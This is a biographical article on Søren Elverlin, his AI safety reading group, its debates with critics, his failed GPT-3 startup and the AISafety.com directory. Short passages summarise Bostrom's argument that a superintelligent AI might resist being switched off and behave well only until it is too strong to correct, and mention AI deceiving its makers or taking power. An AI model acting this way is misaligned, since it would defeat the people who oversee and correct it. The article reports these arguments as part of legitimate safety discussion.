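# Søren Elverlin and the founding of the AISafety.com Reading Group

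## Elverlin's background and his route into AI safety

Søren Elverlin is a Danish software developer who hosts the AISafety.com Reading Group, which meets online each week to discuss an article on AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. He took up the subject in 2014, founded the discussion group AI Safety Danmark in 2016 and bought the AISafety.com domain in 2017.

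Elverlin is more an organiser than a researcher, and is of interest mainly for how long he has kept going. The reading group held its 327th meeting in 2025, where it discussed a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He also recently posted an announcement of a *Danish AI Safety Conference*, the first national conference on the subject in Denmark. It is harder to establish how a working programmer came to do all this, because he has written little about himself. The public record consists of a three-sentence biography, a retrospective on a failed startup, and some years of forum comments and event notices.

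### The field he came to

Much of the early discussion of AI safety took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Its founding texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote mostly between 2006 and 2009, later published as the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. They teach a way of weighing evidence and argue that a machine much smarter than people would not share human values unless someone took great care to build them in. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI (2016) described its work as basic research on the technical questions that smarter-than-human systems raise. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, places the start of formal work in the 2000s, when researchers began to treat AI systems as rational agents that maximise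 expected value and to ask what such agents would do in the real world.

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would far outperform the best human minds in nearly every field. He argued that a machine able to improve its own design might go from human-level intelligence to far beyond it, perhaps very quickly (a "hard takeoff"). Its intelligence would not make it benevolent, since almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and it might behave well only until it was too strong for anyone to correct. People would therefore need to know how to control such a machine, or give it the right values, before they built one. Bostrom and others called this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent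 collapse of humanity's prospects. That September MIRI started a *Superintelligence* reading group on LessWrong, which covered the book in 29 weekly parts.

### What the biography is worth

The only direct account of how Elverlin started is on the *About us* page of AISafety.com, now a directory of AI safety resources, where he is project lead and works on the back end. According to his entry there, he read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and then "set out to verify whether AI risk was real". The entry ends with the statement that "protecting his family is his greatest motivation". The first quotation suggests that he had met a disturbing claim and wanted to check it before acting on it. The entry does not cover how he checked it or how long that took.

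This evidence is not as strong as it could be. The entry is unsigned and written in the third person. It comes from a preview copy of the page, in which placeholder Latin still fills part of a colleague's entry. No live page with the same wording has turned up, so the team may have changed or dropped these lines before publication. The text also dates from 2023 at the earliest, since two colleagues' entries mention that year. It was therefore written at least nine years after the reading it describes, and people's accounts of their own past become neater over that much time. Still, the parts that anyone can check hold up. The group has passed 300 meetings, and a forum comment from early 2016 fits the description of a man trying to verify something.

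An account named SoerenE posted that comment. Elverlin is not known to have said publicly that the account is his, but the overlap leaves little doubt that it is. In *AI Safety reading group*, SoerenE told LessWrong readers that he was hosting a weekly group, with the next meeting on a Wednesday evening.

A later notice, *AI Safety Reading Group*, advertises a Wednesday group on Skype and gives Elverlin's Skype name as the way to join. The SoerenE profile (Danes write "oe" when they can't type "ø") also lists Copenhagen meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Elverlin is the contact for the autumn 2025 meetup. He now also posts under his full name.

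### Asking for the other side

One of the earliest entries in *All of SoerenE's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's page for Elverlin's older account, is his introduction in *Welcome to LessWrong (January 2016)*, a thread for newcomers. He wrote that he had read "some of" the book edition of the Sequences and found himself worrying about "unfriendly strong AI", meaning a very capable machine whose goals conflict with human welfare. According to the biography, he had read the Sequences two years earlier, but he had apparently not finished them when he wrote this, at least not in that edition.

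People on such forums were discussing AI at the time. OpenAI had launched the month before, promising to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) had responded with a parable in which well-meaning people mail instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb to every household. OpenAI's staff then took questions on Reddit. SoerenE thought one of them had misunderstood the concern, and he followed a Reddit user's links to two press articles about AI researchers who were not worried. He found the arguments in them "really poor", but suspected that the journalists had garbled a more reasonable case and that he was attacking a straw man. So he asked LessWrong for precise reasons why the risk of extinction from AI was not just small but "for practical purposes equal to 0". He invited answers from people who believed this and from people willing to make the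 best case for it.

Looking for the strongest opposing argument is a good way to test a worry, but he set the bar too high by looking for proof that the risk was zero. Someone can put the risk at one in a thousand and still think that other problems come first, and failing to find proof of zero doesn't show whether the true figure is closer to 0.1% or 50%. One commenter came near this point by suggesting that the real disagreement was about urgency. By that reasoning, anyone who knew that human-level AI would arrive in 2200 could relax, anyone who knew it would arrive in 2020 could not, and people who do not know the date need some plan for the early case. Another commenter recommended *Superintelligence*. A third pointed SoerenE to an older thread on the same question, and he thanked them and wrote that it was exactly what he was after.

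He continued these discussions through 2016. When a commenter put the chance of unfriendly AI before 2116 below 1%, SoerenE asked why. The commenter found the idea of an AI improving itself into "godhood" "vaguely magical". SoerenE broke the idea into four claims: an AI improves its own intelligence, the improvement feeds on itself, the AI reaches superintelligence that way, and the process can fairly be called "runaway". A second critic pointed out a missing premise, that nothing stops the process, since populations also grow exponentially until something stops them. SoerenE answered that he had meant the AI to meet obstacles and overcome them, which restates the premise without defending it. He responded more persuasively to the "magical" objection, arguing that nobody knows how people will travel to the stars either, yet the sentence "humans will visit the stars" plainly means something.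 He also conceded that superintelligences do not exist and that it is "an open question if they ever will".

Elsewhere in these comments, he recalled that when he first encountered the hope that a superintelligent AI would solve humanity's problems, it sounded to him like a clickbait headline about one weird trick. He added that an idea can be suspicious without being wrong.

He also checked smaller claims, such as one made in the Sequences and elsewhere that a spaceship could get so far away that nothing from Earth could ever catch it. This seemed false to him in classical physics, but he knew little about relativity and had never found an authoritative source, so he asked for one. Another user pointed him to the expansion of space. Elverlin then found it "moderately clear" that the thought experiment was possible, but asked for a more authoritative description, preferably with numbers.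 The user replied with a rough condition, v + dH > c, where v is the ship's speed, d its distance, H Hubble's constant and c the speed of light.

### Chapman, Jaynes and the outside view

A longer exchange, later than the rest, shows how Elverlin handled a dispute that he did not feel able to judge. In the thread *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, his critics quote *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?*, a reply that Kevin Van Horn (2017) put online on 7 July 2017. The argument therefore took place that month or later, when the reading group was already running. The exchange is good evidence of Elverlin's habits of mind soon after he founded the group, but only indirect evidence of how he made up his mind about AI.

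The dispute concerned E. T. Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University who held that probability theory extends logic to uncertain statements and supplies the only consistent rules for doing so. He relied on a theorem by Richard Cox. Cox required, among other things, that the plausibility of "not A" depend only on that of A given the same information, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depend only on that of B and on that of A once B is known. Any system that meets all his requirements is ordinary probability on a different scale. This mattered on LessWrong because, according to one commenter, Yudkowsky thinks Bayesian probability can do basically all the reasoning anyone needs.

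The writer David Chapman objected in *Probability theory does not extend logic* that the result covers only propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". It does not cover predicate logic, which can express relations among objects and general claims such as "all ravens are black". Chapman wrote that Jaynes was "completely confused" about how probability and logic relate.

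SoerenE wrote that he did not know enough logic to evaluate the argument. He instead used what the forum calls the outside view, which means judging a claim by who makes it and how others have received it, without working through its content. He weighed Chapman's description of himself as a Buddhist, engineer, scientist and businessman, and the scornful tone of Chapman's essay, against Jaynes's professorship and two works with roughly 10,000 and 5,000 citations, and leaned towards Jaynes.

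A commenter replied that Chapman had a doctorate from MIT and had published papers on artificial intelligence, which arguably qualified him better than physics qualified Jaynes. SoerenE thanked him, admitted that his background check had not gone back far enough, and wrote, "This substantially weakens my case." He remained sceptical because a couple of searches had turned up nobody except Chapman who criticised Jaynes's book. Others told him that plenty of people did, and one named a paper by Friedman and Shimony against a different part of Jaynes's work. SoerenE was delighted with the paper because it had peer review, publication in a physics journal and 29 citations, all of which he expected of serious criticism and found missing from Chapman's essay.

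When someone pressed him on whether he understood the logic, he took back part of his opening disclaimer. He wrote that he could probably evaluate the arguments but had not thought it important to do so. He cared about whether the outside view "works as a technique for evaluating such controversies".

In this case the method worked only moderately well. It is quick, a layman can use it, and because SoerenE published his reasons, a stranger could refute one of them with a single fact. He deserves credit for conceding at once. But the method could not resolve ambiguous evidence. SoerenE took the absence of critics as a sign of a good book, while the commenter who had corrected him took it as a bad sign. The relevant credential was also in mathematical logic, not physics or citations. Van Horn, who was defending Jaynes, granted that Jaynes was not versed in mathematical logic and that probability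 theory does not extend predicate logic, a point he had thought "too obvious to mention". Chapman was therefore right on the narrow question, contrary to what SoerenE's indicators suggested.

People who worked through the argument didn't always agree either. *Probability Does Extend Logic*, another defence of Jaynes, goes through Chapman's objections by category and dismisses them as mostly a matter of notation and ambiguous English, whereas Van Horn conceded the main one. A layman who saw two of Jaynes's defenders disagree might reasonably go back to counting citations.

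In January 2016, Elverlin read two articles about well-credentialed AI researchers who saw no danger from AI. He set aside the researchers' standing, called their arguments poor, and looked for better ones.

### His work, and what he has not made public

During these years he seems to have earned his living as a programmer. In *Retrospective* (2023), his account of the failed startup, Elverlin mentions the "comfortable software development job" that he began preparing to leave in early 2021. He adds that he did not feel competent enough to work directly on technical alignment, the research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He does not name the employer, describe the software, or say whether he already had that job in 2014. The biography and his forum profiles mention no schooling or degree.

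The more serious gap in what is known about his route into the field is between 2014 and January 2016. There is no public record of what else he read or whom he talked to in that time, and he has not said when he concluded that the risk was real.

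## How the reading group began in 2016 and 2017

In January 2016 Elverlin asked LessWrong for the best case against worrying about AI. By the end of that year he had founded a discussion group on the subject, AI Safety Danmark, according to *About us*. There seems to be no public account of who joined or how often they met. *AISafety.com Reading Group*, the reading group's listing on a forum for the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), invites visitors to "our Facebook Group AI Safety Danmark".

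The same people were probably behind both AI Safety Danmark and the reading group, which makes the two easy to confuse. AI Safety Danmark has a Danish name and presumably Danish members, while the reading group was advertised by Elverlin in English and open to anyone with Skype. The biography mentions 2016 only in connection with AI Safety Danmark, and Elverlin seems never to have explained whether the reading group grew out of that organization or was simply its evening activity.

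### Working through *Superintelligence*

The reading group went through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* early on, and a method for discussing it already existed. MIRI had produced a preliminary reading guide in 2014, and Katja Grace used it to run the LessWrong discussions of the book on MIRI's behalf. Every Monday at 6 p.m. Pacific time, starting on 15 September, she posted a summary of about half a chapter with some notes and a few questions, and readers argued in the comments. In *Superintelligence reading group*, she told people without time to read the book that they could still join, since she would provide summaries. The discussions ran until the end of March 2015.

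Elverlin's group seems to have gone faster. When a LessWrong meetup in Stockholm later read the same book, at about a chapter every two weeks, he left some advice under the notice for one session, *Meetup : Superintellignce chapter 2* [sic]. He wrote that his Skype group had followed the plan that MIRI's guide labels "Ambitious" and had liked it. He also agreed with the guide's recommendation to split chapter 9, on controlling a superintelligent machine, in two. Bostrom first discusses ways to limit what the machine can do and then ways to shape its goals, and Grace had given each topic its own week.

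Elverlin had made slides for 30-minute summaries from chapter 7 on. The Stockholm group had planned summaries of the same length, so he gave its members the link. He also told them to look at the comments on Grace's posts. The slides may start at chapter 7 because Bostrom's argument gets more abstract there, as he turns from how a superintelligence might come about to what it would want. Elverlin may equally have noticed that people were not doing the reading.

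The comment clearly shows that the group's plan came from MIRI's guide. Grace's influence on Elverlin is less certain. He knew her discussions and thought them worth reading, and like her he made room for people who had not read the book, but many book-club hosts would have thought of that on their own. The two formats also differed a good deal. Grace's readers wrote comments whenever it suited them, while Elverlin's group talked at a fixed time, after a host had presented the text.

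### The announcement of January 2017

Elverlin announced the reading group in a short post on LessWrong in the last week of January 2017. He linked to a list of what the group had covered so far, on the Danish website airca.dk, and gave the time of the next meeting as Wednesday 1 February at 19:45 UTC. He published slides before each meeting and presented the article himself, so people could come without having read it.

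In winter, 19:45 UTC is 20:45 in Denmark. A later notice lists 18:45 UTC, which is the same Danish time in summer, and the notice for session 327 also lists 20:45. The group has since moved from Wednesday to Thursday and left Skype, but it apparently still starts at 20:45.

The text for 1 February was Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). Sotala had written the first version the previous September, and the journal *Physica Scripta* later published a revised one. He asked how much more capable than people an AI could become, and how easily it could get there. He drew on research into human expertise and intelligence and considered how far it applied to machines. Elverlin's own arguments about this on LessWrong in 2016 had mostly been about what the words meant, while Sotala brought some evidence to the question.

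In another LessWrong thread, Elverlin, posting as SoerenE, recommended a blog post that Sotala had published in April 2016 on how an AI might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else without a sudden leap in ability. He added that Sotala had titled it "Part 1" but never written a second part.

The meetings settled into a routine, which *AISafety.com Reading Group* describes. They begin with small talk and introductions. The host then summarises the paper in about 20 minutes, and the members discuss it and whatever else comes up before choosing a paper for the following week. The summaries go on YouTube.

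### Whether the group started in 2016

The announcement shows that the group was already meeting by late January 2017, but Elverlin did not say in it when the meetings began. The list of past readings would probably answer the question if it gave dates. Because it does not, the slides are the best evidence.

By the time of the announcement, Elverlin was publishing slides before every meeting. He told the Stockholm group, in his advice to them, that he had started making slides at chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*. The group had therefore probably reached at least that chapter by January 2017, and it had probably finished the book, since its next text was an article. The book has 15 chapters. If the group read one chapter a week, as the advice about splitting chapter 9 suggests, it needed 16 meetings and started no later than 12 October 2016. If it read two chapters a week, it started by early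 December. On either assumption, the group started before January, because only four Wednesdays that month came before the announced meeting.

This reasoning could fail if Elverlin made slides for some articles before he made any for the book. That seems unlikely, because he said the slides began at chapter 7. The group therefore very probably started in 2016. *Superintelligence* may well have been its first text, but the group could have read something else before it.

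The session count doesn't settle whether Elverlin's group began in July 2016 or January 2017. The group met weekly at first, was meeting every two weeks by July 2021, and reached session 327 in September 2025. If it had met weekly until July 2021 and never skipped a meeting, it would have held about 370 sessions by September 2025 from a July 2016 start, or about 345 from a January 2017 start. So it must have skipped a little over 40 meetings (about five a year) if it began in July 2016, or about 20 (about two a year) if it began in January 2017. Holidays alone could explain either rate.

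The group may also have switched to fortnightly meetings well before July 2021, and the switch may not have been permanent. The AISafety.com directory's *Media channels* page lists the meetings as fortnightly, but the notice for session 327 lists them as weekly, on Thursdays.

### The argument under the announcement

In response to the announcement, one reader suggested that Elverlin also advertise on r/ControlProblem, a Reddit forum about AI risk. Another doubted that the subject needed a reading group, and asked what evil an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine about as capable as a person in all areas) could commit that a sufficiently capable human or group of humans could not.

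The discussion then turned to Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who helped start the American atomic bomb programme. The critic argued that Szilard could probably have built a bomb that would wipe out humanity, yet people are still here, and nobody credits the successful development of a "Friendly Hungarian". The joke is aimed at "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for the opposite of the "unfriendly" kind that worried Elverlin. When challenged, the critic pointed out that Szilard had thought up the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting fallout, and might have had access to what he needed to make one. The critic thought many people alive today are clever enough to destroy humanity.

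The replies appear to be Elverlin's. They fit the way he argued in 2016, when he liked to restate a claim precisely and then identify the part he rejected. He asked whether Szilard would have done better to campaign openly for human extinction or to secretly add kilotons of cobalt to a test device. He gave each plan less than one chance in a thousand of working, even if Szilard had wanted everyone dead. He thought the disagreement was about whether many humans could already kill all humans. He accepted that long-term AI safety would probably be a bad priority if they could, but he "strongly" denied that they could. The most likely candidates he could think of were Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, and he was 99.99% sure that even they would leave survivors.

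This was useful because it turned a vague complaint into a question of fact. But he did not show how he arrived at his numbers, and 99.99% is a lot of confidence about a kind of war that nobody has ever fought.

He also conceded more than he had to. Being able to kill everyone is different from being likely to do it. Almost all people want the human race to continue, and anyone who didn't would still need help from many people who did. Bostrom worried that a machine might not share that goal and might not need human help. Such a machine would add to the danger even if many people could already destroy humanity. Still, the concession has some merit. If many people had that ability, they might destroy humanity long before any machine could, so there would be a case for working on that threat first.

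The critic answered that no existing AGI could do as much damage as Trump or Putin, and that the number of people able to do tremendous damage would probably grow. The critic also asserted that an AGI acting without human influence would never be more likely to destroy humanity than malicious or incompetent humans using technology that included AGI.

The reply was, "I think I agree with all your assertions :)". This conceded less than it seems to, because the last assertion is much weaker than it sounds. Hardly anyone in AI safety expects a dangerous machine to appear without human influence. Most expect people to build one and get its goals wrong, which the critic had counted as human incompetence. A person could therefore agree with the critic and still think that AI was the greatest danger of the century.

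Agreeing with the second assertion was riskier. Elverlin (if it was him) did not contradict himself, because tremendous damage is much less severe than extinction. But if enough people one day gained the power to kill everyone, he would have to follow his own rule and call AI safety a bad priority.

He added one correction and apologised for it as a nitpick. His conditional was that if many humans can kill everyone, then AI safety is a bad priority. The critic had said the "opposite" was that if no humans can kill everyone, then AI safety is probably a good priority. This roughly negates each half of the conditional, and the result neither contradicts the original nor follows from it. The actual negation is that many humans can kill everyone and AI safety is a good priority anyway.

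He was right, and the point matters more than he suggested. Proving that nobody alive could wipe out humanity would have removed one reason for thinking AI safety a bad priority, but it would not have shown that AI safety was a good one. For that he needed an argument about what machines might do, which he did not offer in this exchange.

### The domain and the map

At the end of January 2017 the reading list was still on airca.dk, so either Elverlin had not yet bought AISafety.com or he was not using it for the group. The biography gives the year of purchase but no month, price or seller. The reading group, the startup whose failure Elverlin later wrote about, and the directory he now leads have all used the AISafety.com name.

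By then he was also helping with other people's projects. In the spring of 2017, SoerenE offered to promote an online event to the reading group the following evening, and asked whether the date in a title should read May instead of June. He wrote that he could take part from 19:00 UTC. In what looks like a follow-up, he apologised and said he had missed the event because he had not put it in his calendar.

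Later he drew a *Map of the AI Safety Community* and posted it on LessWrong. It comes after the argument about Jaynes in his comment history, so it dates from July 2017 at the earliest, and probably from later that year. He also put a copy on AISafety.com, so the site was in use by then, and another on r/ControlProblem, the forum the reader had recommended in January.

Elverlin's model was a map of the rationalist community, the loose network of people and blogs around LessWrong, which Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex had drawn in 2014. In *Maps of mindspace*, a blogger praised the map's in-jokes and found it useful because it showed parts of his own intellectual neighbourhood that he did not know well, though he doubted he would have time to visit them. Elverlin hoped for a similar effect and wrote that readers might find "inspiration to visit new places".

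He made the map with Fractal Mapper 8, a program for drawing maps of imaginary worlds. Organisations appear as cities and smaller dwellings. The size of each reflects how much Elverlin thought it contributed to AI safety, and its location and borders reflect what he thought it focused on. He gave no method for measuring these contributions and admitted that some of the choices were difficult. He asked for corrections and promised to include them in a new version.

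Some readers did not want the map on the forum. One downvoted the post and explained that LessWrong's guidelines discouraged discussion of the community itself. Elverlin thanked him. Even so, Elverlin's LessWrong profile, SoerenE, now shows the map first among his top posts, above the announcement of the reading group.

Another reader would have put the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) closer to effective altruism, since it was also concerned with suffering more generally. He noticed that Elverlin had misspelled the first name of the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, asked what the criteria were for including fiction, and suggested three more works. In version 1.1, Elverlin swapped FRI with OpenAI and DeepMind and corrected the spelling. He did not state any criteria for fiction, but of the three suggested works he added only the *Crystal Trilogy*, the only one with an AI as its main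 character.

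## What he did with the group, and his move to full-time work

Elverlin seems never to have written down the reading group's purpose, but he ran it in public for years, and the texts and guests he chose are some evidence of it. The weekly meetings let him critique at length the kind of opposing argument he had asked for on LessWrong in 2016, sometimes with the person who had made it.

### Replies to critics

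In December 2018 James Fodor, writing as Fods12, posted a five-part critique of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, he argued that Bostrom keeps changing what he means by "intelligence". Sometimes Bostrom means the ability to do nearly every mental task people can do, sometimes a single quantity like IQ, and sometimes skill at prediction and planning.

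Fodor thought a fast takeoff requires intelligence to be a single quantity, because only then can a machine's rate of improvement be proportional to its current level, which gives exponential growth. A machine that could do research, hack computers and manipulate people would need the full human range of abilities. But a machine with that range could also ponder moral dilemmas and criticise its own desires, so he thought it very unlikely to keep wanting only paperclips. He found absurd goals plausible only in a machine that was merely good at planning. He concluded that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes all of Bostrom's steps likely.

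The objection is serious, but readers' comments weakened it. One reader pointed out that separate abilities could reinforce each other. If x is a list of abilities and A a table of how strongly each one speeds up the growth of the others, their growth under dx/dt = Ax can run away, much as a single quantity's can. The reader required all the eigenvalues of A (the growth rates of the system's basic patterns) to be positive, though one is normally enough. Fodor replied that abilities might equally hold each other back, and that Bostrom had not made this argument anyway. Fodor was right that Bostrom needed to give readers a reason to expect reinforcement, but he had made the stronger claim that there was "no reason" to expect runaway growth from a mix of abilities.

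He conceded more about goals, telling the same reader that a reflective machine might still end up with aims opposed to human values, though not such narrow ones. His point about paperclips still holds, but it is much less reassuring.

In a short reply, Elverlin told Fodor that the group had discussed the critique over two sessions and that he had found it worthwhile to answer it paragraph by paragraph. He linked to the recordings. Few people answer a forum post so thoroughly. Fodor responded in detail to several people who had typed out their objections, but he seems not to have replied to Elverlin there, perhaps because he would have needed hours to watch the recordings rather than minutes to read a comment.

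Elverlin had the same trouble in 2020. That July the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned the classic arguments for AI risk in a 158-minute interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Elverlin strongly recommended the interview and answered it with 80 minutes of video across sessions 196 and 197. His main complaint, in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI*, was that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in "The AI Foom Debate", an exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how abruptly AI might improve itself. He added that podcasts are a poor format for close criticism because people speak imprecisely and don't give references.

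The interviewer, Howie Lempel, pointed him to four documents in which Garfinkel had written up some of the same arguments, and said he probably wouldn't have time to watch the videos. Elverlin answered that he had seen the documents but dismissed them early on, which "might have been a mistake", and promised to read them carefully. It was a mistake, because he was complaining about a lack of precision and references. His main complaint was also narrower than it may sound, because if Garfinkel had the wrong target, his criticism doesn't refute Bostrom's own arguments, but people may still believe in AI risk because of bad versions of them.

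By 2025 Elverlin was preparing sessions with a critic. In session 328 the group discussed chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue, in that chapter, that training an AI to behave well does not reliably give it the goals its makers intended. A participant named Petr had written a substantial critique, and he and Elverlin gave a joint presentation before a point-by-point discussion. In *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, Elverlin wrote that they had put "quite a bit of effort into trying to understand each other", though they still disagreed about the conclusion. This arrangement was better than the earlier ones because Petr could object immediately when Elverlin misunderstood him.

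The group was not neutral, since Elverlin hosted it himself and defended Bostrom in the replies to Fodor and Garfinkel. But it spent two evenings on one blogger's objections to Bostrom, which people who only want to spread a conclusion don't usually do.

### Guests and the Drexler session

Elverlin, a programmer who ran the group over Skype in his spare time, also invited authors to the calls. In his 2019 notice, *AI Safety reading group*, he listed nine previous guests, including Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Roman Yampolskiy, Matthijs Maas, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. Stuart Armstrong was about to be the tenth, presenting his research agenda on working out a person's preferences.

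It also included Hanson and Eric Drexler, who did not share Bostrom's view. Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky in the foom debate. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, had proposed that advanced AI would take the form of many separate services, each built for a particular task. On that view, nobody needs to build a single machine with its own goals, and much of Bostrom's argument would no longer apply.

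Elverlin compiled most of the questions for Drexler's visit in advance, though the group did not get through them all. Drexler asked him not to put a recording on YouTube. When a reader who had missed the session asked how Drexler had answered two of the questions, a participant wrote down what he remembered.

One question concerned an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that "tool" AIs, which only give information or advice, will tend to lose out to "agent" AIs, which act for themselves, because agents are more useful. This threatens Drexler's proposal because, if Gwern is right, people who start with services will turn them into agents. According to the participant's notes, Elverlin put the question as though tool versus agent were the same contrast as distributed versus centralised processing. Drexler denied this and went on to talk about centralisation, which he thought had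 no particular significance. He said that even within one neural network, different processes switch on for different tasks, and one can think of them as different services.

The participant suspected "some mutual misunderstanding" and did not think they had dealt with tools and agents at all. If the notes are accurate, Elverlin's wording was at least partly to blame. Even a highly distributed network can pursue a goal, so Drexler could fully answer the question about centralisation without rebutting Gwern's argument. The notes are one person's memory, though, and Drexler could have returned to the original question after rejecting the comparison.

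The other question was about Drexler's expectation of steady progress without theoretical breakthroughs. He repeated his view that a system good at counting the leaves on a tree would not be good at steering a Mars rover, even if the same learning algorithm had produced both. The participant could not find any clear arguments for this.

Elverlin gave no reason for the group's move to fortnightly meetings by July 2021. He was preparing to leave his job around then, so he may have had less time to make slides.

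### A startup to study GPT-3

Elverlin's May 2023 retrospective is his fullest account of his career, and in it he credits the group with a direct part in that career. In early 2021 he began to take seriously the possibility that very capable AI would arrive sooner than he had assumed. He had ruled out doing technical research himself, so he aimed to improve his skills, add to the field's capacity and find some other way to contribute.

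The group then read Ajeya Cotra's essay "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models". Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed practising alignment on existing models that might already contain more knowledge about some task than their users have, by getting them to put that knowledge to good use. Elverlin took from the essay the value of working with models that are really useful, and a company with paying customers seemed a natural way to do that.

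He founded it with Volkan Erdogan, Timothy Aris and Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. They planned to automate companies' office work with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and receive data for alignment research in return.

When a reader asked how business data could help with alignment, Elverlin explained that some office tasks require a little strategic judgement, and that GPT-3 consistently failed at these while people did not. For example, a customer might ask whether a product can arrive before a certain date. The honest answer under the normal procedure is "just barely not", but the order would be very profitable, so a sensible employee would bend the procedure. The team could not get GPT-3 to do this. Elverlin thought such failures might be symptoms of a general inability of large language models to reason strategically. The team hoped to find the limits of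 this inability by automating these tasks, along with simpler and similar ones.

The answer mattered because a model that cannot plan strategically is much less likely to deceive its makers or take power from them. If language models in general had this weakness, they would become dangerous later than Elverlin feared.

He put in 420,000 kroner of his own, about $55,000 by his conversion, and drew no salary, while the others received modest pay. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported work on existential risk, added $50,000. (EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces that a Transformative AI Fund is replacing it.) In November 2021 he gave the company a 20% chance of success, and his colleagues agreed. The grant application had put the chance of failure at 60%. He mentions both figures without comparing them. They are consistent if he allowed a 20% chance of an outcome between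 success and failure, or if he wrote them at different times. Otherwise, the application implied a 40% chance of success, twice the figure he gave his colleagues.

In the spring of 2022, a personal contact helped Elverlin sell a preliminary project to a large company for $1,300 a month. He wrote an Outlook plugin to check Word documents that were not quite standardised. It took longer than he expected because some requirements emerged late, but the client was very satisfied. The project produced neither the data he wanted nor much money. A full year at that price would bring in $15,600, compared with the roughly $105,000 that he and the fund had put in. Miles's role became redundant once they had a customer, and he left on good terms. Aris left half a year later for a PhD.

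The full project was to use several GPT-3 models, each fine-tuned for one stage of the work, to handle incoming emails. It would start with a shared mailbox, sending each message to the right members of a department. The design looks more like the collection of AI services Drexler describes than Bostrom's single agent. The team knew less than it had thought about Microsoft's cloud platform and OAuth, a standard for giving one program access to another. It hired consultants, with mixed results.

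Then the client's own automation department insisted on acting as an intermediary between Elverlin's software and its users. He objected unsuccessfully, and soon discovered that the department had started a rival project. The users liked his version when he presented it, but the person who was supposed to advocate for buying it put off the decision for a month, and Elverlin correctly guessed that the company would choose its own software.

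Elverlin believed that it was wrong in principle to advance AI capabilities, so he kept the company as quiet as he could, which also made it harder to raise money and find customers. One reader commented that a startup should think big and raise a lot of money, but that would have meant advertising what Elverlin wanted to keep quiet. Another reader suggested doing the customer's work by hand at first, to see whether anyone would buy it. Elverlin thought that this might have been feasible if he had warned the customer that service would be slow for the first few months. It would have let the company fail faster, which he called "highly desirable".

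By mid-April 2023, after 18 months, the main customer was not going to commit and Microsoft was preparing to build language models into Office. The third reason for stopping was that experiments with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, suggested that GPT-3 had failed at the strategic tasks because it was a weak model, not because strategy was especially difficult. Elverlin called his theory "now falsified".

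That is fair for the strong form of the theory, because if a better language model can do the task, language models in general are not incapable of it. The result does not show that GPT-4 was a good strategist, and he gives few details of the experiments. It also reveals a weakness in the plan, because no amount of data about GPT-3 could have shown whether a flaw was specific to GPT-3 or common to language models. He needed a stronger model to find out, and OpenAI developed one independently of his work.

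Still, he had spent his own money on a theory that would have given him a reason to worry less, and when the evidence went against it, he said so publicly. He also believed he had learned a lot.

### How sure he is now

In 2016 Elverlin called it an open question whether superintelligence would ever exist, but he now has few doubts that the risk is real. In forum comments he has given a 5% chance to nothing dramatic happening before 2031, and estimated that delaying AI by five years would cut existential risk by about ten percentage points. He does not expect a stable outcome in which people lose power to machines but survive, because those who are powerless and in the way "just end up dead". He has also accused the leading AI companies of behaving "strongly unethically". He is 80% certain that he would greatly reduce his involvement in AI safety if 2031 arrived and nothing dramatic had happened.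 He did not define "dramatic", which makes this a weaker test of his views than it seems, but most people with strong views on AI offer no date at all. In May 2025 Fodor posted an essay on why he was still sceptical about AGI by 2030.

### The directory and the Danish conferences

When he closed the business, Elverlin expected the company to change direction and perhaps contribute in some other way. A year later, on 18 May 2024, Elverlin, plex and colleagues (2024) announced in *AISafety.com* that the domain now hosted a directory of courses, communities, jobs, events, funders and other resources for people who want to work on AI safety. They had often heard that newcomers could not find these things. *AISafety.com* credits Elverlin as "project owner and funder", and the team relied on volunteers and his own money.

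He no longer pays for the project alone. According to *About us*, it runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for one full-time and one part-time salary. The fund lists two grants for 2026, of $29,000 and $121,000, to support Alignment Ecosystem Development, the organisation behind the directory, which Bryce Robertson leads. Robertson has described a schedule of checking for new events twice a week and going through most of the lists every three months. Elverlin is project lead, but Robertson seems to do most of the daily upkeep.

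It is not clear that Elverlin still works on AI safety full time. He was "fully committed" to the startup, which suggests he had left his programming job by late 2021, though he never gives a date. He does not appear to have said how he has earned a living since the startup closed, or whether either of the directory's salaries is his.

The reading group has outlasted the startup. *Communities*, the directory's list of groups, showed it as active as of 30 March 2026. According to its entry there, AI Safety Danmark, also active, "hosts a regular online reading group". This is probably Elverlin's, which would make the Danish group, at least nominally, the host of the international one.

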